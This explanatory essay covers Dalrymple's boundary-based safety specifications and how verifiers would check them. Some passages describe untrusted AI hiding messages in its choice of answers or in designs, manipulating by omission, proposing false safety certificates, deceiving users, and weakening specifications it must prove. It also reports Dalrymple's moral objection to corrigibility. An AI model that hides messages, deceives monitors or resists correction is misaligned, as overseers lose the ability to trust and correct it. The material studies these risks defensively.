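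However, a verifier cannot evaluate prose. Engineers could put a language model inside the specification and pass any history the model judges acceptable, but Turner's objection would then apply in full. If the model is wrong about one history in a million, an ordinary policy will almost never encounter its mistakes, but a search that selects for the model's approval may systematically find them.

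The alternative is to have the model translate the prose into a formula, which researchers call autoformalisation. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives exact conditions for success. Let I be the set of behaviours the user intends and F the set the formula admits. The formula is sound if it admits only intended behaviours (F ⊆ I) and complete if it admits all of them (I ⊆ F). (Lahiri swaps the two terms.) No program can check that F and I are the same set, because only the user knows I.

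For a safety specification, F ⊆ I is the condition that protects people, because the verifier will approve any harmful history that F allows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns about weak or vacuous specifications, which pass verification without capturing what anyone wanted. The risk is greater if one AI system both writes the specification and searches for the proof, because a weaker specification is usually easier to prove.

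The translations are already useful in software. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the hundreds of real bugs in a benchmark drawn from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. GPT-4 did substantially better than GPT-3.5, so newer models should do better still. But these conditions describe what one function should return, which is a much smaller task than describing harm.

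Language models can also help people check a translation. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a trial with 15 professional developers on benchmark problems, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

The same method could work for boundaries. Suppose one candidate definition counts any puncture of the skin as a violation and another counts only punctures that do lasting damage. The system would show a reviewer a history in which a nurse gives an unrequested vaccination and ask whether it is acceptable. If each answer eliminated half the candidates, ten answers would reduce 1,000 definitions to one. The method can't find a mistake that all the candidates share, so if every definition omits asbestos,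 the system will never ask about it.

Boundaries are therefore still easier to specify for proof than values, but by less than before. AI systems can easily draft formulas for either, but people still have to check them, which is harder the more those people disagree. Nearly everyone will agree that a crate landing on someone's foot violates a boundary. Residents want different things when a city has to decide whether to accept more noise for more jobs, so no formula can be correct for all of them. Specifying the boundaries of institutions is more like the noise question than the crate question.

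### Dalrymple's target in 2026

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple said that frontier models seem to have learned the natural abstraction of what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He said this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. If he is right, being a natural abstraction no longer distinguishes boundaries from values, and the main reason for settling for boundaries is weaker.

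Alfour disagreed, arguing that if morality were like integration in calculus, it would have a canonical definition and whole classes of problems with settled answers, whereas people still argue about abortion, prisons and redistribution. Dalrymple replied that mathematicians formalised the integral centuries after they had worked out the area of a circle. Bodily boundaries meet Alfour's criteria somewhat better than goodness does, since Critch has proposed a definition and most cases involving skin are settled.

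The evidence for Dalrymple's new view is thin. He said his confidence returned through talking to the models, and that existing benchmarks do not capture the quality he means. Ivan Vendrov (2026), who thinks Dalrymple understands existential risk from AI better than almost anyone, found his recent writings "quite strange". Dalrymple agreed with Alfour that models often try to deceive their users. He would not trust them in critical systems without formal verification tools, so even on his new view someone has to write specifications for those systems.

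He has also turned against the kind of objective he proposed in 2022. He told Vals that optimising for single-dimensional measures of the state of the world is "essentially, the root of all evil". The night watchman's utility function, a minimum over all citizens, is such a measure. A pass-or-fail limit on named events is better because it leaves nothing to maximise.

Dalrymple had left his post as director of the ARIA programme by July 2026, when he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). According to the podcast's notes, his preferred target is the bodhisattva, in Buddhism someone who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings. He means an AI that is fully aware, serves others and refuses to be misused. He now objects to corrigibility on moral grounds too, because he thinks it trains minds to believe that they have no say in what happens to them. According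 to the notes, he has also given up the assumption behind the Open Agency Architecture that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He still values proofs for checking software written by untrusted AI systems and for letting well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another.

The podcast also describes a way to use an untrusted AI without defining harm for the answer itself. Engineers specify a problem so tightly that only one answer is acceptable, using as many as fifty tie-breaking rules. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, the AI could hide about ten bits of its own message in its choice among them, but a single acceptable answer leaves it no choice in which to hide a message. Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP could eventually run on solutions of this kind. Where it works, this method is better than a boundary specification because people do not have to agree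 on what counts as a violation. It does not suit a robot in a warehouse aisle, which must choose among many acceptable paths while people walk about, so the robot's specification must still state what may not happen to them.

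## Whether intact boundaries are enough for safety

People could still come to serious harm even if engineers drew everyone's boundary in the right place and the verifier showed that the AI system would almost certainly never breach one. Lakin never claimed that intact boundaries were enough, and in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* he asked for examples of harm that doesn't pierce a membrane, his word for a boundary. Readers supplied many, and Dalrymple judged seven test cases.

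The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is about existential safety, so if any of these gaps lets an AI kill everybody, boundaries alone are not enough. A gap that leaves one person exposed is a defect, but it does not disprove the hypothesis.

### Disease

Dalrymple conceded early that preserving boundaries does not prevent natural cancer, because a tumour grows from the patient's own cells and nothing crosses her boundary. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's account of his plan, according to which using the AI to prevent cancer deaths would even conflict with boundary preservation, presumably because a treatment has to enter the body. The rule therefore forbids uninvited treatment. It does cover a cancer that the AI causes. If the AI's factory leaks benzene, the benzene crosses a worker's boundary and reaches her bone marrow years before she develops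 leukaemia. Natural cancer will not kill everybody, so this concession weakens the hypothesis only a little.

A pandemic might spread without violating any boundary, though Dalrymple counts pandemics, along with violence, among the things the rule would prevent. Viruses are a harder case than violence because they generally do not force their way through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients. A commenter on Lakin's post could not explain why only the virus's entry is a violation without referring to the cell's preferences, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary. The same problem arises for whole bodies, since people breathe in influenza along with the air. If engineers treat the lining of the nose as part of the passive boundary, the virus arrives by a regular route, and infiltration can be zero while an epidemic spreads.

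Dalrymple's prediction-error definition works better because he attaches a condition to the regular routes. An input that exceeds the boundary's "operating conditions" pierces the boundary even if it enters through the ears or nose. A virus that kills one in ten of the people it infects would presumably pierce the boundary, while a common cold would not. In practice, the engineers would have to specify a permitted range for each route into the body and list the pathogens that the AI may not make, release or help anyone else make.

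### Air, water and food

Suffocation and starvation harm a person by keeping something out of the body, unlike poison, which puts something in. In one of the seven cases, a person destroys all your food sources without touching you, and Dalrymple answered that this would almost surely not pierce your boundary. This follows from his definition, because a burnt field affects you only through the food that no longer reaches your mouth. A model that allows influence only through the interface already predicts your hunger, and adding other causal routes would not improve the prediction.

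An AI could kill everyone without breaching their boundaries, so preserving boundaries is not sufficient for safety. Dalrymple said that his agenda would therefore need "a handful of constructive goals" as well as prohibitions, and named clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. Such goals are easy to express as features. For example, each person's water feature could be min(0, w − 20), where w is the number of litres of clean water that person can get on their worst day.

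Boundary specifications need a further repair to handle pollution, which adds up across sources. A commenter under Lakin's post imagined an AI that releases a small amount of toxic gas, and a billion such AIs that together make the planet uninhabitable. A verifier that compares each system with a baseline in which only that system does nothing could approve all of them. If the atmosphere can absorb a thousand tonnes of the gas a year before anybody falls ill, a billion systems may each emit one gram a year. Every specification then has to contain that limit, and somebody has to count the systems, because a verifier can't determine how many there are by examining one.

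The same commenter mentioned an AI that makes food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its work. Lakin had suggested that membranes might extend to property, which would protect food sources from destruction. The commenter replied that their food sources belong to a farmer. Burning the farmer's crop would violate his property, but buying it would not violate any boundary. On an island where 1,000 households each eat a tonne of grain per year and the harvest is 1,200 tonnes, an AI that makes fuel from grain could buy 500 tonnes at a price the farmers like. The remaining 700 tonnes would feed 700 households, and 300 would go hungry because of sales that every buyer and seller agreed to. Buying up the farmland would have the same effect more slowly.

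The utility function of Dalrymple's night watchman already includes a term for this, each citizen's shortfall from baseline access to natural resources. With such a floor in the specification, the verifier would reject the purchase of the grain. But a floor can conflict with a boundary, so the engineers have to choose what the floor requires of the AI. If the harvest fails and one farmer hoards what is left, an AI that must keep everyone above the floor may have to break into his barn. An AI that only has to avoid pushing people below the floor can leave the barn alone, but then people starve.

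A commenter under the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* described a slower catastrophe. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. It has not broken through anyone's boundary. If its behavior is judged against a baseline in which it does nothing, it gets a perfect score, because stopping maintenance counts as doing nothing. Lakin tentatively replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft and so a violation. This works only for an AI that made a promise. A better repair would be to limit dependence, for example by requiring that human crews could always take over water, power and food supplies within a week. The republican tradition in political philosophy gives a reason for such a limit. It holds that a slave whose master never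 interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A specification that only counts boundary crossings does not measure that kind of power.

### Changing people's minds

Three of Dalrymple's seven verdicts concern influence through ordinary channels:

- Giving someone free food that she would have bought anyway is probably fine, as long as she has the usual control over whether to accept it.
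- Offering her a bad trade that she will accept because of somebody else's advertisement is definitely not a violation, because the AI did not corrupt the tendency it exploits.
- Showing her the advertisement is "maybe" a violation, depending on whether its effect resembles that of typical human interactions.

He added that existing advertising is already pretty bad, and called this "a weak point" of the concept. The rule would need additional criteria against psychological harm, including superpersuasion, which is persuasion more powerful than any human could manage.

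The weakness comes from the definition of a boundary. Eyes and ears are regular routes, so a rule against influences that bypass them does not prohibit manipulating someone with a well-chosen sentence. Lakin's post also claims that people are not manipulated if their mental boundary stays intact, but this is true only if the definition of that boundary already rules out manipulation. Critch's version, which the compilation quotes, is narrower. He wants an AI not to interfere with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts "in a way that diminishes the human's autonomy" to decide whether to correct the AI. Protecting one decision is easier than protecting a whole mind, but somebody still has to define which ways of changing a person's mind diminish her autonomy.

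In 2024, Dalrymple and his co-authors announced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on an online forum. A reader there objected that a boundary specification looked achievable but was clearly not sufficient for safety, because it could not allow desirable mental influences while forbidding undesirable ones. The reader asked what specification would let people radically change their ideas without being driven insane, and expected that finding one would not be much easier than specifying human values in full.

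Instead of offering one, Dalrymple proposed cutting off the influence. In his answer about advertising, he suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. AI supervisors of roughly human ability, confined to a sandbox, would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. On the forum he applied a similar rule to systems at AI Safety Level 4 or above, a high level on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities. He said such systems should influence minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed on beforehand. For example, an AI could design a bridge that changes how people see the town across the river, but it could not write to them. Dalrymple accepted that general-purpose chatbots at that level would have to wait until somebody solved the full problem of alignment with human values, but he argued that world-changing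 economic growth did not require such chatbots.

A commenter under Lakin's post thought a ban on communication was probably not a realistic option, because countries already use AI systems against one another in economic competition and advertisers have an incentive to manipulate. This is a strong objection to an industry-wide ban, though a single project could still adopt one. Dalrymple noted on the forum that a malicious system might get round the ban by hiding messages in irrelevant details of its engineering designs. He expected to reduce the risk by training the system to avoid needless complexity and biased choices between equally complex designs, and wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. The reader replied that hidden messages were only one way to do harm indirectly. A system can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and training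 against complexity would probably remove helpful details nobody had thought to request.

Dalrymple also suggested a criterion for deception proposed by Mariven. Applying it would require engineers to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which Dalrymple said was certainly not entirely accurate. It would also conflict with the advice in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to avoid predicting people wherever possible. For example, a model that simply lets a worker walk in any direction doesn't represent her beliefs, so the criterion couldn't be applied to it.

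### Permission

Boundary rules can also forbid too much. In Dalrymple's example, a patient needs some way to tell an AI that a surgeon may cut out her tumour. He prefers Critch's boundary protocols to his own version of boundaries in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, provided that somebody can work the protocols out. He hoped that Critch could start writing them down with help from participants in an upcoming workshop.

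A minimal version is easy to write. The world model keeps a record of permissions, each of which names a person, a kind of crossing, who may carry it out and when the permission expires. The forbidden event for person i is then

Dᵢ = at some step, something crosses i's boundary without a valid permission from i.

Reviewers can evaluate this rule on a single history, as they can for other named events, but it is hard to define "valid" consent. Lakin says in the comments under the compilation that consent resolves the surgery case, but that in many other cases it does not cancel the violation. He gives no examples there, but a signature obtained at gunpoint is an obvious one. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so the rule would forbid treating her unless it included a default permission for emergencies, and children need someone to decide for them.

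Permission to cross a boundary must also not be something the AI talked the person into giving. An AI that can talk people into anything can get genuine signatures approving every crossing it wants to make, so the weak protection of minds also weakens the protection of bodies. This seems a stronger reason for Dalrymple's ban on communication than the psychological harm he mentions.

Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing asked under the same dialogue whether euthanasia is always a violation. That depends on what the specification scores. Euthanasia is always a violation if the specification scores whether a person is still functioning afterwards, but not if it scores crossings without permission and the patient asked to die. If an AI only has to refrain from violations itself, engineers can avoid the question by forbidding it to take part and leaving the matter to doctors and the law. A night watchman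 can't avoid it because it also counts violations by other people. It must either stop the doctor or let her continue, and countries disagree about which is right.

### How much is too much

Miyazono found it hard to think of one universal rule for acceptable amounts of toxins, exhaled carbon dioxide and ethanol, though he acknowledged that this might reflect his own limits.

A limit of zero on carbon dioxide would make sharing a room a violation, because exhaled breath contains about 4%, roughly a hundred times the outdoor concentration. A limit on the concentration in the room works better, and British and American workplace rules already set one, an average of 0.5% over eight hours. Ethanol needs two limits, a low one for exposure without permission and a higher one for exposure with it. Even the low limit can't be zero, because orange juice naturally contains traces of ethanol. The two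 limits would allow a guest to drink a glass of wine she asked for but forbid somebody from secretly pouring the same amount into her juice. Even botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, has an acceptable dose, since doctors inject tiny amounts of it to reduce wrinkles.

Engineers can copy existing exposure limits for known substances. For a new chemical that an AI invents, the safest default is to allow no exposure until somebody has studied it. The table of limits would be long, but people have plenty of experience reviewing such tables.

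### Whose boundaries

In 2023 Dalrymple wanted to defend "existing sentient beings". A year later, in his dialogue with Lakin, he agreed "to first order" that the relevant boundaries were those of moral patients, namely humans, and to some degree those of animals and plants, and maybe of nations and institutions. The choice between these lists affects whose boundaries a safety specification would protect.

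If animals count fully, the night watchman's utility is always as low as the score of the animal dying the worst death, so a single slaughterhouse would make it useless as a guide to anything else. Giving animals less weight would help, but no theory of boundaries supplies the weights. An AI that only has to refrain from violating boundaries could follow a simpler rule against harming animals, which a solar-panel robot could probably satisfy easily.

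Miyazono asked when a foetus acquires its own boundary, a question similar to the one about euthanasia. Engineers could keep most AI systems out of obstetrics, but a watchman would have to treat an abortion as either a violation of the foetus's boundary or a crossing that the woman has permitted.

The word "existing" leaves out people who have not been born yet. An AI that made it too expensive to raise children could let humanity die out without violating anyone's boundary. The word also leaves out minds that the AI creates. A commenter under Lakin's post described an attacker who wants to hurt a man called Steve, and who does so by creating minds that Steve would care about and torturing them without telling him. Steve's boundary remains intact. A specification that also protected created minds would rule this out, but the commenter expected a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve to find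 some other method that no human had thought of. This problem applies to any written list of harms, and a verifier does not solve it, because it checks only for harms on the list. The commenter would rather give each person a meaningful say in which preferences about them an AI adopts.

The commenters also disagreed about groups. One asked about a fully remote company, which has no obvious membrane except its workers' bodies. Another argued that a family or a friendship has its own membrane, although individuals should get most of the weight. Lakin replied that people do not value most of the possible membranes. Individual boundaries already cover killing a person's family, but they don't cover isolating her from her family, since an AI could block every call between them without touching anybody. A rule against cutting off people's communications would cover this without having to define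 boundaries for families or friendships.

### The risk that nothing passes

The forum reader also objected that each added requirement forbids something more. Since nobody knows the right specification, a conservative designer may require a policy to satisfy many candidates, which the reader thought would probably lead to paralysis. If 20 candidate specifications each independently rejected 30% of useful policies, only about one useful policy in 1,250 (0.7²⁰) would satisfy them all. Doing nothing always passes if the specifications count only the AI's own contribution to harm.

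Dalrymple agreed that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing. But he thought engineers could probably specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing paralysis. His example was a fleet of robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and talk to people only through a highly structured script. He acknowledged that such tasks might not end the acute risk period.

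The reader also worried that an AI might keep the world locked into whichever path its specifications rate as least harmful. Dalrymple's main answer was to penalise the AI for determining more about the future than its task requires. The penalty would depend on how outcomes under the AI's policy differ from those expected if one knew only that the goal had been achieved. Suppose a town builds a new school in half of the modelled histories in which it gets its solar panels. A policy that installs the panels and leaves the chance of a school at one half receives no penalty for its effect on the school. If the policy also ensures that the school is never built, the penalty is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit.

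The reader called this a two-edged sword, because the specification leaves out some things people care about and want to be very likely. In the example, guaranteeing that the school opens takes the same bit as guaranteeing that it never does. This matters little if the AI only installs panels, since the town can build its own school, but it would matter a lot for an AI that was supposed to improve the world in general. Dalrymple also proposed a time limit on the AI's objective as a fail-safe, and the reader asked whether this would remove any guarantee about what happened afterwards.

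Rules based on boundaries are at least less prone to paralysis than rules based on preferences. Dalrymple has proposed a bargaining procedure that considers only actions that leave everyone at least as well off as if the AI did not exist. A critic pointed out that two fanatics could leave no acceptable actions, if each believes that an AI that fails to make the other suffer is worse than no AI. A boundary rule gives neither of them a veto, because leaving someone unpunished does not violate anyone's boundaries.

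### Harm, autonomy and cooperation

Dalrymple took his three aims from Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. They were rules against harm, against disrespect for autonomy and against shutting humans out of cooperation.

Boundaries provide most of the protection against harm that someone inflicts on a body, but none against deprivation, which is why Dalrymple also needs the constructive goals.

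A boundary with a permission rule only partly protects autonomy. It protects a patient who refuses a blood transfusion, even if the transfusion would save her life, which puts respect for her decision above concern for her welfare. It also keeps an AI from drugging her. But it does not keep an AI from manipulating her decision or making her dependent on machines the AI controls.

Lakin did not immediately see how boundaries would help with *cooperation* and asked for an example. Dalrymple answered with his idea of using them to identify humans as players in a cooperative game, but added that he hadn't thought much about it. Being a player may not help a human much. Suppose two AI systems earn 100 together and nothing separately, and a human adds nothing to their earnings. The Shapley value would give each AI 50 and the human nothing, so a guaranteed minimum of resources would help her more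 than being a player.

### The length of the enlarged list

Dalrymple and Lakin agree that boundaries need supplements, though Dalrymple has been more specific about them.

| Addition | Who accepts it | What somebody has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air and water | Both | A minimum standard for each |
| Food and basic natural resources | Dalrymple | A minimum for each person, and its priority over property |
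| Protection from psychological harm | Dalrymple | No adequate definition yet; a ban on communication could stand in |
| A way to permit crossings | Dalrymple wants protocols; Lakin accepts consent to surgery | A definition of valid permission |
| Limits on exposure through the regular routes | Dalrymple, as "operating conditions" | A range for each substance, sound and other input |

Lakin described the extra requirements as "a tractably small set". The hard cases suggest a few more that neither of them listed, such as limits on total pollution, a limit on dependence, and protection for future people and created minds. Even with these additions, the headings would fit on a page, and the numbers under them would probably be shorter than a national building code. The full list would still be far shorter than a complete account of human values.

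But two of the entries, valid permission and psychological harm, have no agreed definition, and both require a judgement about which influences on a person's mind are acceptable. Engineers can avoid most of that judgement for robots that install solar panels and speak from a script, but not for an AI that advises governments or talks freely with the public. A system meant to end the acute risk period would probably have to persuade someone, which would also require this judgement.

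## How a verifier would check a boundary property

A verifier could already check a rule against unwanted bodily contact, because such contact has a definition that a program could use. Valid permission and psychological harm still lack one. Suppose a robot shares a floor with one person for 480 steps, one for each minute of an eight-hour shift, and the specification limits the probability that the robot touches her during the shift to 5%. That limit is too high for a real warehouse, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

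### From a limit to a verdict

Engineers would write the limit in a temporal logic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one option, and in PCTL the limit reads

P≤0.05 [ F≤480 contact ].

F≤480 means "at some point in the next 480 steps", and P≤0.05 means that the event in the brackets has a probability of at most 5%. "Contact" is true when the space the robot occupies touches the space her body occupies, so the formula depends on the engineers marking the right variables as her body. A specification with many forbidden events would have one such formula for each event, joined with "and".

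The verifier then looks for the worst distribution in the credal set. The engineers know only a range for the probability of contact in each step, and that range applies whatever has happened earlier in the shift. Under policy A, the probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.001. In the worst case it is 0.001 every time, so the person gets through all 480 steps untouched with probability 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or 62%. The probability of contact is therefore 38%, and policy A fails. Under policy B, the probability per step lies between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The worst-case probability of contact is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁸⁰ = 4.7%, and policy B passes.

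| Policy | Probability of contact per step | Best case for the shift | Worst case for the shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 4.7% | 38% | fails |
| B | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.5% | 4.7% | passes |
| B, upper end a tenth higher | 0.00001 to 0.00011 | 0.5% | 5.1% | fails |
| B, upper end doubled | 0.00001 to 0.0002 | 0.5% | 9.2% | fails |
| B, lower end at zero | 0 to 0.0001 | 0% | 4.7% | passes |

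Policy A might be as safe as policy B, since its best case equals B's worst, but the verifier doesn't assume the best case. Policy B has little margin, because the highest constant probability per step that meets the limit is about 0.000107. The robot drives the same way in all four rows for B, and only the engineers' knowledge differs. A verifier should be stricter when the engineers know less. However, this gives anyone who wants a policy approved a reason to state a narrow range, and the verifier cannot check whether that range is too optimistic.

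When a policy fails, the engineers need a counterexample that shows them why. A single history with contact would disprove the rule "the robot never touches her", but not a 5% limit, which allows some contact. The counterexample for policy A is therefore a distribution from the credal set (a contact probability of 0.001 in every step) together with enough histories with contact that their total probability under it exceeds 5%. The histories in which contact happens during the first 52 minutes are enough. The engineers can use these histories to decide whether to change the policy or measure the range of contact probabilities more carefully.

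A third outcome, common in practice, is that the verifier neither certifies nor refutes the policy. For most models, it can't compute the worst-case probability exactly, so it computes a sound upper bound, a number that the true probability in the model cannot exceed. Sound bounds are level 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10. A sound bound of 6% for policy B would leave the policy without a certificate, though it may still be safe.

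### One short function for the whole shift

Policy B also passes a cruder calculation, 480 × 0.0001 = 4.8%, and this calculation makes a good certificate. Give every situation a value V. If contact has happened, V is 1 and stays there. Otherwise V is 0.0001 times the number of steps left, so it starts at 0.048. With k steps left, V is 0.0001k. In the next step, contact happens with probability at most 0.0001 and takes V to 1, and otherwise V falls to 0.0001(k − 1). The average next value is therefore at most

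0.0001 + 0.0001(k − 1) = 0.0001k,

which is the value V already had.

So V never rises on average. At the end of the shift, V is 1 in the histories with contact and never negative in the others, so its average is at least q, the probability of contact. That average began at 0.048 and cannot have risen, so q is at most 4.8%.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, and a function like V is a *supermartingale certificate*. The function must be non-negative, be at least 1 wherever a violation has happened, and never rise on average before a violation. Its starting value is then an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The checker only has to look one step ahead from each situation, and it never simulates a shift.

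*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finitely many states, which are models where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The certificate lists one number for each state. The checker replaces each number with the average of the numbers one step later, using the worst action if the policy isn't fixed. If no number goes up, each is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state from its state. The paper proves that such certificates exist for every finite model.

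A verifier needs lower bounds to prove that a policy breaks the limit, and these take more work. If the robot is parked and will never move again, its next state is the same as its current one, so any number passes the one-step test, including 1, which would mean that contact is certain. Chatterjee and colleagues deal with this by adding a second list that bounds the distance to the bad state.

An alternative, the Farkas certificate, shows only that the starting state meets one given limit (*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). A number for every state is more useful in a warehouse, because a monitor could look up the current state during the shift and stop the robot if the risk from there had become too high.

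### Distances that can take any value

A list cannot cover a robot whose distance from a person may be any number of metres. A formula can. Suppose that under some policy the gap d between them grows by a metre each second with probability 3/4 and shrinks by a metre with probability 1/4. Take V(d) = (1/3)ᵈ. Contact means that d is 0 or less, where V is at least 1. The average next value is

3/4 × (1/3)ᵈ⁺¹ + 1/4 × (1/3)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/4 + 3/4) × (1/3)ᵈ = (1/3)ᵈ,

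so V never rises on average, whether d is 3 or 2.37. If the two start three metres apart, the probability of contact is at most 1/27, or 3.7%, however long the shift lasts. One line of algebra has covered infinitely many distances and an unlimited number of steps. (A real room has walls, so a robot can't back away for ever, and the function for a real room would be more complicated.)

A wider range has the same effect here as in the table. If the gap may shrink with probability up to 0.3, the average next value of (1/3)ᵈ can be 1.13 times the current one, so the check fails. The function (3/7)ᵈ passes, but its bound at three metres is 7.9%, above the 5% limit. The robot would have to start four metres away, where the bound is 3.4%.

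Control theorists have used such functions, called stochastic barrier functions, since 2004. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that also proves the system will reach a target. The function starts at 1 or less, must be at least λ in the unsafe region, and must fall on average until the system reaches the target. By the standard result, the probability of failure is at most 1/λ. The paper tightens this bound using the fact that the function can rise only a limited amount in one step, so the system needs many unlucky steps in a row to reach the unsafe region. In the paper's example, proving 99.9% success requires a λ of about 100, compared with about 1,000 under the standard bound.

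For a credal set, the certificate has to work for every distribution in the set. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, treat the unknown quantities as extra parts of the state that never change. In their running example, a point moves along a line from −2 to 150, and a controller can push it forward by up to 0.6 per step. Two unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1, set the drift and the size of the random noise. The certificate is a function of the position and both unknowns, and it must pass the one-step test for all their values. Their program can also divide the unknowns into a region where the limit provably holds and one where it provably doesn't, leaving a small remainder undecided. The warehouse engineers could use this division to work out how precisely they have to measure.

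To apply this to a robot, the engineers would have to fix the robot's policy first and build it into the model. Mallik and Žikelić allow the controller's strategy to differ for each value of the unknowns, but a robot on the floor has no access to those values. The unknowns also stay constant throughout a run, while a credal set may allow the probabilities to change from step to step. A certificate for constant unknowns doesn't necessarily cover changing probabilities.

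### Who searches for the certificate

The function (1/3)ᵈ was easy to find because the gap follows a textbook process. A busy building does not, so an untrusted AI is useful for finding a function there. Suppose an AI wants to make the policy look much safer than it is and proposes (1/10)ᵈ, which would put the probability of contact at one in a thousand. The average next value is about 2.6 times the current one, so the checker rejects the function, whatever the AI's motives. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

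People need this protection from their own tools as well as from hostile AI systems. Verification programs are large, and Chatterjee and colleagues list four ways they can go wrong: ordinary bugs, mathematically unsound methods, rounding errors, and faults in the other programs they call. They therefore changed Storm, an existing verification program, to output certificates. They proved the theory correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated the certificate checker from the formalized theory. They then used the checker to formally certify, for the first time, the reference answers in a standard collection of verification problems.

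*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network itself as the certificate for digital circuit designs. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded the work. The properties it checks require something to keep happening, for example that a buffer which fills up also empties again. The certificate gives each state a value that must never rise and must fall whenever the circuit goes without the required event. In a finite circuit the value can't fall forever, so the event has to happen. The researchers trained a small network on random runs of the circuit to produce such values. A solver then searched all possible steps for one that broke the rule, and any step it found was added to the training data for another attempt.

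The method solved 93% of 194 tasks with a limit of five hours each, compared with 80% for the better of two commercial tools and 60% for the better of two academic ones. On one type of design, a video controller, it solved none of ten tasks because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten. The tasks involved only deterministic rules about circuits, with no probabilities or people.

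Training usually took less than five minutes and was faster than checking on 97% of the tasks, often by a factor of ten or more, which complicates the claim that certificates are hard to find and easy to check. Checking takes longer because it has to cover every state, while training needs only a sample of runs. Checking was still much easier than solving the problem without a certificate, since the best academic tool needed five hours to finish as many tasks as this method finished in eight minutes. But a trustworthy checker is not necessarily fast, and its speed depends heavily on the form of the certificate. A line of algebra like the one for (1/3)ᵈ takes almost no time to check, while a neural network can take hours.

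### Ten people on one floor

The robot example had one person. If ten people can each be in any of 100 places, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible combinations of positions. A checker that tested a billion combinations per second would need about 3,000 years to test them all, and an eleventh person would raise that to about 300,000 years. This count leaves out speeds, crates, robots and the internal state of each person's body.

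The usual remedy is to split the model into parts and verify each by itself. A part seldom works safely in every possible environment, so engineers state what it relies on and what it provides in return. Computer scientists call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*, and Amir Pnueli introduced it. Suppose a robot works in a fenced aisle with a gate and a signal light:

- The gate's controller assumes that nobody climbs the fence. It guarantees that the light has been red for at least two seconds whenever anybody is in the aisle.
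- The robot's controller assumes that it can see the light. It guarantees that the robot is standing still whenever the light has been red for two seconds.

Together these show that the robot stands still whenever someone is in the aisle, as long as nobody climbs the fence and nothing hides the light. If each controller has 1,000 states, the engineers check 2,000 states instead of a million combinations.

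Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for this. A part has a state s, receives an input i and produces an output. The engineers choose a safety condition φ on its states, an assumption α on its inputs and a guarantee γ on its outputs, and they check two things:

- if φ(s) and α(i) hold, then φ holds in the next state;
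- if φ(s) holds, then γ holds for the output.

The engineers also check that the parts' guarantees, plus whatever they assume about the outside world, imply every part's assumptions. If all these checks pass, the whole system keeps its guarantee.

The reasoning is sound even if two parts rely on each other, as when two robots each stay in their lane as long as the other does. It isn't circular, because each part's output depends only on its present state, and its input affects only its next state. If both robots start in their lanes, both outputs are correct now, so both robots are still in their lanes at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step of the shift.

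Boundaries fit this scheme well, because a person's passive and active boundaries already serve as her inputs and outputs. To verify the rest of the building, the engineers need to know only what she may do at her active boundary, such as walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, and don't need a model of her thoughts. If ten people each work in a separate bay with 100 places and their own robot, the verifier has ten problems of 100 positions each instead of one with 10²⁰ positions.

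However, splitting the model at a person's boundary assumes that nothing gets past the interface, which is what the specification is supposed to establish. The engineers can avoid this circular assumption by giving her part of the model one more input, the force on her body, and assuming that this force never exceeds what ordinary contact produces. The wiring check then requires the robots' parts of the model to guarantee that limit, so the boundary rule becomes a requirement on everything around her. The method stops helping if all ten people can walk into the same bay, because the robot there has to keep its guarantee with ten people around it, and no interface divides the problem.

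The verifier can also split a probability limit across the bays of a building. If it proves that the probability of contact in each of ten bays is at most 0.5%, the probability of contact anywhere is at most 5%, even if accidents in different bays tend to happen together. Each bay has to meet a stricter limit than the building, so the engineers need tighter bounds as the number of bays grows.

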